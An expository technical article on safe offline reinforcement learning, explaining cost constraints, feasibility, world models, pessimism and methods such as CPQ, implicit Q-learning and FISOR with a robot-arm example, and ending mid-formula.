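# Learning safe policies from logged data and fine-tuning them with world models

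## Policies, costs and world models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something, such as a robot or a vehicle, by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward when things go well. The rule it learns for choosing an action in each situation is called its policy. Learning this way usually takes many attempts, and the early ones are nearly random. Random actions are harmless in a video game, but on a physical robot they can break the machine or injure a bystander.

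Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed record of past behaviour instead of by trial and error. Safe offline reinforcement learning also requires the finished policy to obey a safety rule. Some methods use the same record to train a world model, a learned simulator in which the policy can practise without acting in the real environment.

### A robot arm and its log

*FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) includes a task in which a robot arm must reach a target without touching the obstacles around it. The setup has a seven-jointed Franka arm, a fixed camera and a working area 25 centimetres square. A person steered the arm through 200 attempts with a 3D mouse. The arm reached the target without touching an obstacle in 120 attempts, reached it but touched an obstacle in 40, missed it without touching an obstacle in 30, and missed it and touched an obstacle in 10. The collisions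 in a quarter of the attempts are useful because a learner given only clean runs would have no examples of them.

Each attempt, or trajectory, has 80 time steps, and the log has 16,000 steps in total. Every step holds a state (a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and six numbers for the arm's pose), an action (six numbers for the change in pose), a reward and a cost. The reward is 1 when the arm touches the target and 0 otherwise. The cost records unsafe events. It switches to 1 when the arm touches an obstacle and stays at 1 until the obstacle stops moving, so a long shove adds up to more cost than a tap.

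A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in state $s$. The policy that produced the data is called the behaviour policy, usually written $\pi_\beta$. For the arm, it is how the person using the 3D mouse chose actions. The behaviour policy can also be a mixture. For their simulated tasks, Cao and colleagues combined equal numbers of trajectories from a safe policy, an unsafe one and a random one.

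Rewards and costs often arrive long after the action that led to them. Most methods therefore train a critic, a learned estimate of the total future reward that follows an action in a state. A cost critic does the same job for cost:

$$Q^c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t c_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\Big]$$

Here $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight.

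### Soft and hard limits on cost

The usual way to put safety into the problem is to cap the average cost. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state it in essentially this form:

$$\max_\pi\ J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

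Here $\tau$ is a trajectory that the policy produces, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $d$ is the cost limit that the designer picks. This setting is called a constrained Markov decision process.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing the safety rule and count this one among the most popular. They attribute its popularity to convenience, since cost has the same mathematical form as reward. A designer can therefore combine the two into one objective, $J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)$, and optimize it with an ordinary learning algorithm. Training raises the weight $\lambda$, a Lagrange multiplier, while the average cost exceeds the limit $d$ and lowers it once the cost falls below $d$.

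A limit on average cost can still allow very unsafe episodes. With $d = 20$, a policy can finish nine episodes out of ten without touching an obstacle, spend 200 steps pressed against one in the tenth, and still satisfy the constraint. The average also runs over starting positions, as *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) points out, so a policy may be reliably unsafe from one particular start. Suppose the arm shoves an obstacle for 12 steps in one layout out of six and touches nothing in the other five. Its average cost is 2, which doesn't identify the bad layout.

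A designer could instead cap the probability of a violation, for example by requiring that at most 5% of episodes contain any contact. When cost is 0 or 1 at each step and there is no discounting, the probability of at least one violation cannot exceed the expected number of violating steps, so a limit of $d = 0.05$ guarantees the 5%. But this limit is much stricter than the 5% rule. A policy that touches an obstacle for 40 steps in one episode out of twenty meets the rule, yet its expected cost is 2. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also note that an expected-cost limit can imply a limit on probability without being equivalent to it. At $d = 20$ the bound gives no guarantee, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

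A soft constraint limits expected cost, while a hard constraint allows no violation in any state. Let $h(s)$ be a measure of danger that is positive when state $s$ violates the constraint and zero or negative otherwise. The hard constraint is $h(s_t) \le 0$ for every $t$. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* that safety-critical industry needs hard constraints, though they concede that these push policies towards excessive caution.

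It may look as if setting $d = 0$ would do the job. On paper it does: costs are never negative, so an expected total of zero leaves no room for violations. But a cost critic is a neural network with approximation errors, and its output will hardly ever be exactly zero. Zheng and colleagues therefore estimate a different quantity, the worst value of $h$ along the future trajectory under the best available policy:

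$$V_h^*(s) = \min_\pi \max_t\ h(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s$$

This number can go well below zero when there is room to spare, so a small error does less harm.

### States that are already lost

No policy can satisfy a hard constraint from every state. Ma and colleagues use emergency braking to show why. A car whose brakes can slow it by at most $a = 5$ m/s² needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop from speed $v$, which is 10 metres at 10 m/s. A car at that speed 8 metres from a wall has hit nothing, and its logged cost is zero at every step so far. Even under full braking, it will hit the wall in a little over a second, still moving at about 4.5 m/s. At 12 metres the same car can stop if it starts braking within a fifth of a second.

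A state is feasible if some policy can avoid all future violations from there, which is equivalent to $V_h^*(s) \le 0$. Ma and colleagues allow a cost limit above zero in their definition, but the strict definition is the useful one for hard constraints. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) also distinguishes what is possible from what a given policy achieves. For example, a driver who always brakes at 2.5 m/s² needs 20 metres to stop from 10 m/s. That driver will crash if the wall is 15 metres away, even though the state is feasible because harder braking would prevent the crash. In the paper's braking simulation, a policy trained for 50 steps drove into states where it could no longer stop in time, while one trained for 10,000 steps mostly avoided them.

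In logged data, a cost of zero at some step means only that no violation had happened yet. The mistake that caused a crash happens some time before the first recorded cost, so the learner has to work backwards to find it. Looking only a short way ahead does not help much. When Yang and colleagues ran a controller that planned five steps ahead, with no condition on where the plan ended, it kept up its speed until a violation was unavoidable and then braked as hard as it could.

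### Inside a world model

Looking ahead requires a way to predict what an action will do. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the term "world model" now covers everything from small learned simulators to large video generators. In reinforcement learning, it more narrowly means a learned function that predicts the next state and the reward from the current state and an action. In safe learning, the function also predicts cost.

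Predicting raw images takes a lot of computation, since a 64 by 64 colour picture contains 12,288 numbers. A latent world model compresses each picture into a much smaller code and predicts codes instead. A recurrent one also carries a memory from step to step, because a single picture does not show how fast something is moving or what is hidden behind the arm. The best-known example is Dreamer, and *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes its third generation. Cao and colleagues build on that design and add a cost decoder. For the arm, the parts are as follows.

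| Part | In symbols | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$ | Updates the memory $h$ from the previous memory, code and action |
| Encoder | $z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$ | Compresses the current observation $x_t$ into a code $z_t$, with the memory as context |
| Dynamics predictor | $\hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$ | Predicts that code from the memory alone, without the observation |
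| Observation decoder | $\hat x_t \sim p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t)$ | Reconstructs the observation |
| Reward decoder | $\hat r_t \sim p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t)$ | Predicts the reward |
| Cost decoder | $\hat c_t \sim p(c_t \mid h_t, z_t)$ | Predicts the cost |

The memory $h_t$ and the code $z_t$ together form the model's state. (In this table $h$ is the memory, not the danger measure above; both notations are standard.) Dreamer also has a small network that predicts whether the episode continues.

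All the parts train together on stretches of recorded observations and actions from the log. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a loss with two kinds of term. One kind penalises the decoders for assigning a low probability to the image, reward or cost recorded in the log. The other compares the encoder's code with the dynamics predictor's forecast, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This comparison mainly trains the predictor to match the encoder. In Dreamer it also trains the encoder, with a tenth of the weight, to produce codes that are easy to predict. Too much of this training would make the codes perfectly predictable by removing all their information, so Hafner and colleagues ignore the comparison when the divergence is below a small threshold.

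After training, the model can produce a rollout, a sequence of imagined steps:

1. The encoder turns a recorded moment from the log into a starting state.
2. The policy picks an action for that state, which need not be the action in the log.
3. The sequence model updates the memory, and the dynamics predictor supplies the next code in place of a camera image.
4. The decoders read off a predicted reward and cost, and the loop returns to step 2.

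Dreamer predicts rollouts of 16 steps, which would cover a fifth of one of the arm's attempts. The critic estimates the reward beyond that point. Training then shifts the policy towards actions that did well in the rollouts, and a safe version also trains a cost critic on the predicted costs. None of this requires decoded images, so the observation decoder can go unused. Its purpose was to make the codes retain what the images showed.

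After the starting state, no real observations enter the loop. Each predicted state becomes the input to the next prediction, so its errors carry forward. These errors need not ruin predictions in familiar situations. Given five frames of an unseen video and a list of actions, Dreamer predicted the next 45 frames of a maze and of a four-legged robot. But Jeen (2024) warns in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that learned simulators can be "pathologically incorrect" outside their training data. The gap between that data and what a policy later meets, known as distribution shift, is the central difficulty of learning from a log. The cost decoder has especially little data to learn from, since every example of contact in the arm's log comes from 50 trajectories.

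### Where the experience comes from

In online learning, the policy acts in its environment while it trains, so training in a physical environment can cause real collisions. In purely offline learning, the only data from the environment is the log. A world model can turn 200 logged trajectories into millions of imagined steps, but those steps contain no new observations of the environment. Offline training lets a policy learn to be safe without causing accidents during training, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy will behave safely once deployed.

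In offline-to-online learning, the policy trains first on the log and then in the real environment. The second stage is called online fine-tuning. After each attempt by the real arm, Cao and colleagues add the new trajectory to the data and update the model. This stage provides data that the log lacked, but it again exposes the arm to real collisions. Further training on imagined experience alone is also called fine-tuning, and it carries no collision risk during that training.

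Most published comparisons were run in simulation. Safety-Gymnasium, by Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), is a suite of tasks in which robots drive to goals, press buttons or push boxes. They incur cost for entering hazardous areas or hitting pillars and fragile vases. In some versions, the policy sees only camera images. DSRL, by Liu and colleagues, is a collection of datasets with more than 75,000 logged trajectories from 38 tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a similar suite called BulletSafetyGym and the driving simulator MetaDrive. The datasets record both reward and cost.

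In DSRL results, a policy counts as safe if its average cost stays below a set limit, so a "safe" policy may still hit things in every episode. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) follows the standard test, which uses cost limits of 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 10, 20 and 40 for the other two simulators. Cao and colleagues used a stricter standard for their real robot arm, counting any attempt that touched an obstacle as a violation, however brief the contact.

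## Why a fixed log makes safety harder to learn

A log may lack the information needed to tell a harmless action from a dangerous one, so a policy trained on it can be unsafe however good the learning algorithm is.

### Two environments, one log

Suppose that in state $s^*$ the robot arm hovers beside an obstacle, and that the person with the 3D mouse never took action $a^*$ there. Suppose also that two environments are identical except for what $a^*$ does in $s^*$. In environment A, the action slides the arm through a gap and saves time, while in environment B it drives the arm into the obstacle.

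Both environments would produce the same log with the same probability. A learning algorithm's only input is the log, so it returns the same policy in both cases (or the same distribution over policies, if it is randomized). Suppose the policy takes $a^*$ in $s^*$ with probability $p$. In B, each visit to $s^*$ then ends in a collision with probability at least $p$. A policy that is guaranteed safe in both environments must therefore either have $p = 0$ or avoid $s^*$. If A is the real environment, that policy misses the faster route with no gain in safety.

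More data of the same kind doesn't help, because a million attempts that all avoid $a^*$ fit A and B equally well. *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contains a related formal argument, with two small environments and a log that has many samples of every state-action pair except two, which never appear.

If we assume that similar actions have similar effects, logged actions close to $a^*$ carry information about it. A neural network's output for an unlogged action depends on some assumption of this sort. The assumption may be reasonable for the reward from moving slightly faster, but it fits collisions poorly, because the cost jumps from 0 to 1 within a fraction of a millimetre.

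An online learner can try $a^*$. If the outcome is always the same, one trial shows whether $a^*$ is safe, but in environment B that trial is a collision. Random outcomes require more trials. To rule out a violation rate of 5% with 95% confidence, a learner needs 59 trials in a row without a violation. If the rate is 5%, 59 trials will produce about three violations on average.

### Choosing the lowest estimate

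Without an added safeguard, a learner will not avoid actions that are missing from the log. Its cost critic outputs an estimate for any action, and training moves the policy towards actions with low estimates, including those whose estimates are low only because the critic is wrong.

Suppose a state offers ten unlogged actions, each with a true expected cost of 1.0, and the cost limit is 0.3. All ten are unsafe. The critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. Any single estimate has only an 8% chance of falling below the limit. But the policy takes the action with the lowest estimate, and the smallest of ten normal draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean:

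$$1.0 - 1.54 \times 0.5 \approx 0.23$$

The chosen action therefore looks safe on average, and at least one of the ten has an estimated cost below the limit 57% of the time. With a hundred such actions, at least one estimate is almost certain to fall below the limit, and the lowest averages about −0.25, which is impossible for a real cost.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analyse the same effect for rewards and call it spurious correlation. Their simplest case is a single choice among several actions, where the learner averages the logged rewards of each. If the noise in one reward has a standard deviation of 1, the average is typically off by 0.1 for an action logged 100 times and by 1 for an action logged once, so the highest average can easily belong to an action that hardly appears in the log. Each average is unbiased on its own, but using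 the same data to estimate the values and choose an action introduces bias. The problem can be worse for actions that never appear, because nothing keeps a network's errors centred on zero.

Jeen observed this in a simulated maze. As the logs became smaller and poorer, the predicted values rose, but the policies' actual returns stayed low. In another test, Jeen removed every leftward move from the log and asked for policies that reach two goals. The standard method overvalued the missing moves and reached neither goal, while a version that lowered the values of unlogged actions reached both.

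An online learner would soon correct the error in the ten-action example. The arm would take the action estimated at 0.23 and incur a cost of about 1.0, and the next update would raise the estimate. If one trial is enough to correct each estimate, the learner makes 0.8 such mistakes on average with ten actions and about eight with a hundred. An offline learner cannot try the action, so the error stays in the critic until someone deploys the policy.

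### How one error spreads

Most critics learn by bootstrapping, which means that the training target includes the critic's own estimate for the next step. For cost, the update is

$$Q^c(s,a) \leftarrow c + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')}\big[Q^c(s',a')\big]$$

The log contains the state $s$, the action $a$, the cost $c$ and the next state $s'$. The new policy chooses the next action $a'$, which may be one that the log never shows in $s'$. If so, training fits the critic to a target that includes an extrapolated value.

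Suppose the critic estimates 0.23 for a state whose true value is 1.0, an underestimate of 0.77. If the arm always passes into that state and $\gamma = 0.99$, the estimate one step earlier is too low by 0.76, and the estimate twenty steps earlier is too low by 0.63. This happens even if the log covers those earlier steps thoroughly, because their training targets are computed from the critic's estimates of later states. Training longer doesn't correct the error, since it only fits the critic more closely to the wrong targets.

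New errors also join the old one along the way, since the policy prefers low estimates in every state. If each step contributes an underestimate of $\delta$, the total can reach $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, or a hundred times $\delta$ when $\gamma = 0.99$. (Errors in a world model's rollouts also build up, though there they run forwards in time.)

### Why costs suffer more than rewards

Reward critics bootstrap too, but costs are much rarer than rewards. In *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024) point out that most state-action pairs in safe offline datasets have zero cost, so a critic trained on them predicts very low costs for almost everything in the log. When they mapped the states of one environment, rewards were spread evenly, while costs appeared as isolated points and clusters.

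Some actions that can cause violations have no recorded violations in the log only by chance. If an action causes a violation 1% of the time and the log contains 100 examples of it, there is a 37% chance that none of them shows a violation. The violation rate estimated from the log would then be zero.

*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) addresses the rarity of recorded violations. An expert marks only the first unsafe step in a trajectory, and the method spreads that step's cost over the whole trajectory while keeping the total the same. This leaves the optimal policy unchanged and gives the critic a cost signal at more than one step. The method makes better use of the recorded violations, but it cannot supply any that are missing from the log.

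Cost estimates also have to be right in absolute terms, because safety depends on comparing them with a fixed limit. If a cost critic underestimates every action by 0.5, an action with a true cost of 0.7 passes a limit of 0.3. A reward critic that is off by the same amount for every action still ranks them correctly, so the policy makes the same choices. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, train their two critics differently and make the cost critic deliberately pessimistic.

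Underestimating the cost can also remove the penalty meant to enforce the limit, because the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty's weight, falls whenever the estimated cost is below the limit. With an estimate of 0.23 and a limit of 0.3, the weight shrinks, although the true cost of 1.0 would make it grow. An online learner can use the cost of real episodes, but an offline learner has to estimate it. In *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025) identify this as an obstacle that ordinary offline learning does not face. Every multiplier update needs a cost estimate for the current policy, and the log may cover few of the many policies that training passes through.

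### Coverage and pessimism

The theory of offline learning has a precise measure of how well a log covers a policy. Let $\mu^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps discounted, and let $\mu_D(s,a)$ be the share of the data made up of that pair. The coverage coefficient, also called the concentrability coefficient, is the worst ratio between them:

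$$C^\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{\mu^\pi(s,a)}{\mu_D(s,a)}$$

Suppose a policy spends 2% of its time on one move through a narrow gap, and that move makes up 0.01% of the log. The coefficient is then at least 200, and it would be infinite if the log never contained the move.

Some results assume that the log covers every possible policy. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) describes this uniform coverage as a convenient but strong assumption. It is especially awkward for safety because it requires recording every dangerous action many times. Partial coverage requires only that the log cover one target policy, usually the best one.

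Partial coverage can be enough if the learner is pessimistic, meaning that it treats poorly covered actions as bad until shown otherwise. The algorithm of Jin and colleagues works backwards from the last step of the task:

1. For each state and action, estimate from the log the immediate reward plus the value of the next state.
2. Subtract a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$, where $h$ is the step number. The penalties must be large enough that, with probability at least $1-\xi$, no estimate is off by more than its penalty.
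3. Pick the action with the highest remaining value, and carry that value back to the previous step.

If $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\hat\pi$ the learned one, the reward lost satisfies

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} \le 2 \sum_{h} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

The expectation is over the path of the best policy. Once the penalty is subtracted, no action looks better than it is, so the learner can't choose an action because of a lucky overestimate. A penalty can still make the learner miss a good action, but the penalties along the best policy's path limit that loss. In a small deterministic environment, they shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of times the log contains the step in question. A hundred times more examples of that path therefore cut the bound to about a tenth, while extra examples elsewhere don't change it.

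Jin and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound for environments with a linear structure, so no algorithm can do better there in the worst case, except by factors that depend on the size of the problem. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reviews sharper bounds, in which the loss also depends on how random the outcomes are along the good path.

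For costs, the learner adds the penalty instead of subtracting it. In the ten-action example, adding 1.0 to each estimate cuts the chance that any of them falls below the limit from 57% to about 0.3%. The same penalty would also make the learner reject an unlogged action with a true cost of only 0.1 about 95% of the time. The arm in environment A loses its shortcut this way.

The bound covers only lost reward, so it does not limit how often the policy will violate a constraint. If the best path hardly appears in the log, the bound can exceed the largest possible loss, which makes it useless. It also assumes that the logged rewards and next states come from the environment in question and depend only on the recorded state and action.

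Real logs can break that assumption. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, studies hidden confounders, unrecorded factors that influence both the logged actions and their outcomes. In Shao's example, airline ticket prices and sales both rise during holidays, and a learner that ignores the season may infer that higher prices increase sales. Something similar could happen with the arm if the operator cuts a corner only after seeing free space that the fixed camera misses. Corner-cutting would then look safe in the log. This kind of pessimism gives little protection, because the misleading examples may be plentiful and the penalties on them small.

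### Guarantees for constrained problems

Ko and colleagues extend partial coverage to problems with constraints. Their algorithm reweights the logged data, which avoids separate cost estimates for policies that the log doesn't cover. With high probability, the policy it returns is within $\varepsilon_n$ of the best allowed reward and breaks each limit by at most $\varepsilon_n$, with both measured as discounted averages per step. For $n$ logged samples and a coverage coefficient of at most $C^*$,

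$$\varepsilon_n \approx C^* \sqrt{\frac{\log(\cdot)}{n}}$$

where the logarithm grows with the number of candidate policies and critics. They call such a policy near-feasible. Coverage that is ten times worse takes a hundred times more data to offset.

The result requires $C^*$ to be known in advance and the samples to be independent, but consecutive steps of one robot attempt are not. The set of candidate critics must contain the exact value function of every candidate policy, which nobody can check for a neural network. Some policy must also keep its costs strictly below every limit. This last condition excludes the hard constraints that matter most for safety, because no policy has a cost below zero and so none can stay strictly below a limit of zero.

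Ko and colleagues compared their algorithm with seven earlier methods on eight simulated BulletSafetyGym tasks. They scaled costs so that the limit was 1, and scaled rewards to be comparable across tasks. Their algorithm stayed within the limit on every task, with an average cost of 0.30. The only earlier method to average below 1 imitated just the logged trajectories that stayed within the limit, and the worst averaged 3.80. But the new algorithm also had the lowest average reward of the eight methods, 0.30, and on one task it scored zero for both reward and cost, so it avoided violations there without achieving anything.

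Another way to get a guarantee is to guard against every environment that fits the log. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put an interval around the estimated probability of each transition. For a state-action pair logged $N$ times, the half-width is

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the interval misses the truth. With $\delta = 0.001$, that is about 0.19 after 100 examples and 0.02 after 10,000. The method then assumes the worst probabilities inside the intervals. It allows an action only if, even in this worst case, the policy can still reach the target without entering an unsafe state with high enough probability. In most of their experiments, this prevented unsafe policies and also improved performance, particularly when data were scarce.

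The method works on environments with a finite list of states, and the designer must know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. That knowledge largely resolves the two-environment problem, because the designer knows whether $a^*$ can lead to a collision. If it can, the worst-case calculation accounts for the collision, and if it cannot, environment B is ruled out. Nobody has a list of possible transitions for an arm that sees only camera images.

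Guo and colleagues bound how far the learned policy's discounted cost can exceed the behaviour policy's. If the two policies differ by at most $\epsilon$ in every state, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions, the bound is proportional to $\sqrt{2\epsilon}/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a maximum cost of 1 per step, this comes to about $10{,}000\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, before a further correction. The discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when $\epsilon$ is below about 0.00005, which makes the learned policy almost a copy of the behaviour policy.

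A policy that imitates a log is only as safe as the behavior it copies. The operator of the robot arm, for example, touched an obstacle in a quarter of the logged attempts. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) trained policies to imitate entire logs from DSRL, the benchmark collection described earlier, and the policies exceeded the cost budget on at least twelve of fifteen tasks. They therefore select safer trajectories before training a policy to imitate them. To test the selection, they judge whether each of 200 randomly sampled trajectories went over budget. In their main setting, the procedure has at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection in which more than a quarter of the trajectories are unsafe. If no selection passes, it doesn't issue a certificate.

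The procedure issued a certificate on four of the fifteen tasks, while the trained policies stayed within budget on twelve. The certificate covers only the training data. Haroon and Fleming measured the policies' cost by running them in simulation, and do not claim to bound it.

### What offline training avoids

These difficulties don't make online learning the safer choice. Offline training causes no violations while it runs, whereas an online safe learner may take many unsafe actions before it settles on a good policy (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025, *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*). Methods that aim to keep exploration safe from the start typically rely on strong assumptions, such as partly known transitions.

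The advantage of offline training ends when the policy is deployed. The same paper reports that offline policies are often either unsafe or overly cautious, and it shows both problems with a policy that takes a requested cost level as an input. The policy's actual cost was above the requested level on some tasks and well below it on others. The paper proposes keeping the trained network fixed and adjusting only the requested reward and cost, using cautious trials in the real environment. The method's safety guarantee holds with high probability, and the supporting theory assumes a nearly deterministic environment.

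## Staying with the actions in the log

One response to these difficulties is to train on the log alone and keep the policy close to the logged actions. This avoids violations during training, and the critics learn only from transitions that happened, whereas a policy trained in a learned simulator can exploit the simulator's errors. If the policy keeps to actions taken in similar situations, the log also contains evidence about their effects.

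A policy that stays close to the log also copies its unsafe behaviour. Capping the estimated cost to prevent this can conflict with staying close to the log, as Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) point out in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Deleting the unsafe trajectories removes the conflict but also discards their good stretches, which often earn high rewards. A better method would select individual actions from the log rather than whole trajectories.

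### Marking unlogged actions as unsafe

Constraints-penalised Q-learning (CPQ), the method that Xu and colleagues propose, treats an action as unsafe if the log doesn't support it. It works as follows:

1. Train a generative model on the logged actions. The model compresses each action into a code, and the codes of typical logged actions resemble draws from a standard normal distribution. Then sample actions from the current policy and flag those whose codes differ from that distribution by more than a threshold.
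2. Train the cost critic on the log, with an extra term that raises its estimates for flagged actions. The weight on this term stops growing once those estimates average more than 1.5 times the cost limit.
3. Train the reward critic, but count future reward only where the estimated cost is within the limit $d$:

$$Q^r(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[\mathbf{1}\{Q^c(s',a') \le d\}\,Q^r(s',a')\big]$$

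4. Train the policy to maximise $\mathbf{1}\{Q^c(s,a) \le d\}\,Q^r(s,a)$.

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Xu and colleagues assume rewards are never negative, so zero is the lowest value an action can have.

In the earlier example with ten unlogged actions and a limit of 0.3, the most attractive action had an estimated cost of 0.23 and a true cost of 1.0. If CPQ flags all ten, it pushes their estimates towards 0.45, and the policy gains nothing from choosing an action whose estimate is above the limit. If the generative model misclassifies the most attractive action as a typical logged action, its estimate stays at 0.23 and the policy can still choose it.

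The raised estimates also spread to logged actions close to unlogged ones. Xu and colleagues call the resulting cost critic "distorted" and found that it worked poorly with a Lagrange multiplier, which needs accurate costs, so CPQ uses the critic only as an on-off test. The distortion can still make the policy reject safe actions and can limit its improvement during later fine-tuning with real experience.

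### Learning values from logged actions only

CPQ still has to evaluate whatever actions its policy proposes, which implicit Q-learning avoids. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduced it for problems with rewards and no safety constraint, and several safe methods have since adopted it.

Ordinary Q-learning bases its training target on the action with the highest estimated value in the next state, logged or not. Implicit Q-learning instead trains a second function, $V(s)$, to approximate the value of the best logged action in a state. Its loss is

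$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\big|\tau - \mathbf{1}\{Q(s,a) < V(s)\}\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

where $D$ is the log and $\tau$ is here a number between 0 and 1, not a trajectory. The value that minimises this loss is called an expectile. With $\tau = 0.5$ it is the ordinary average. With $\tau = 0.9$, a squared error counts nine times as much when $V$ is too low as when it is too high, which pulls $V$ towards the best logged actions.

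Suppose the log shows three actions in a state equally often, with values of 2, 4 and 9. Their average is 5. For $\tau = 0.9$, the minimum lies where the weighted errors balance:

$$0.9\,(9 - V) = 0.1\,\big[(V-2) + (V-4)\big], \qquad V \approx 7.9$$

With $\tau = 0.99$ the answer is about 8.9, and it approaches 9 as $\tau$ approaches 1. If the critic wrongly gave a value of 20 to a fourth action that never appears in the log, ordinary Q-learning would use that value in its targets. The 20 has no effect here because the loss contains only logged actions.

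A second loss trains the critic itself:

$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim D}\Big[\big(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

The method needs two functions because outcomes can be random. Suppose an action leads to a value of 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, so it is worth 5 on average. Fitting a 0.9 expectile directly to the outcomes would value it at 9, as if the policy could control which outcome occurs. The second loss averages over outcomes first, so the expectile compares only actions.

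The last step is weighted imitation, which trains a policy to copy the logged actions, with each action weighted in proportion to $\exp\big(\beta(Q(s,a) - V(s))\big)$. In the three-action example, the policy copies the log as it is when $\beta = 0$. The best action gets 48% of the weight when $\beta = 0.1$ and 99% when $\beta = 1$.

A policy trained this way can do better than any single trajectory in the log. Suppose one attempt with the robot arm reaches a position in 20 steps and then hits an obstacle, while another takes 40 steps to reach the same position and then finishes cleanly in 20 more. The value of the shared position reflects the better continuation, so the policy can learn to combine the fast start with the clean finish, which takes 40 steps in total. This is called stitching. Kostrikov and colleagues found that it mattered most in maze tasks, where methods that only evaluate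 the behaviour policy did very poorly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes more generally that offline learning can improve on the log without searching over unsupported actions.

This protection applies only during training, so a trained policy can still produce an action that nobody logged. If the operator sometimes steers left around an obstacle and sometimes right, a policy that outputs a single bell-shaped distribution may centre it on steering straight ahead, into the obstacle.

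### Separating feasible from infeasible states

Zheng and colleagues adapted implicit Q-learning to hard constraints. Their method, FISOR (Feasibility-guided Safe Offline RL), first estimates which states are feasible, then gives the policy a different goal in feasible states than in infeasible ones.

It starts from the danger measure $h(s)$, which is positive in a violation. In benchmark data, as Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, $h$ is −1 when the logged cost is zero and 25 when it is positive. A danger critic $Q_h(s,a)$ estimates the worst value of $h$ that will follow an action if the policy then behaves as safely as it can. Its training target is

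$$Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\{h(s),\,V_h(s')\}$$

Because of the maximum, a future violation raises the value of the states that led to it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a state from which a violation is unavoidable in 20 steps has a value of about 20, even though its own logged cost is zero. A state from which the policy can stay safe forever has a value of −1.

$V_h(s)$ should be the danger of the safest logged action, so FISOR reverses the expectile loss to pull $V_h$ towards the low values. Zheng and colleagues use $\tau = 0.9$, which is cautious because it keeps $V_h$ somewhat above the lowest value. Suppose a state has three equally common logged actions, with danger values of 20, 20 and −1. The state is feasible because the third action is safe, but the expectile is about 2.8, so FISOR classifies the state as infeasible. With $\tau = 0.99$, the expectile would be about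 −0.6 and FISOR would classify the state as feasible.

The policy then learns by weighted imitation, with weights

$$w(s,a) = \begin{cases} \exp\big(\alpha_1 A_r(s,a)\big)\,\mathbf{1}\{Q_h(s,a)\le 0\} & \text{if } V_h(s)\le 0 \\ \exp\big(-\alpha_2 A_h(s,a)\big) & \text{if } V_h(s) > 0\end{cases}$$

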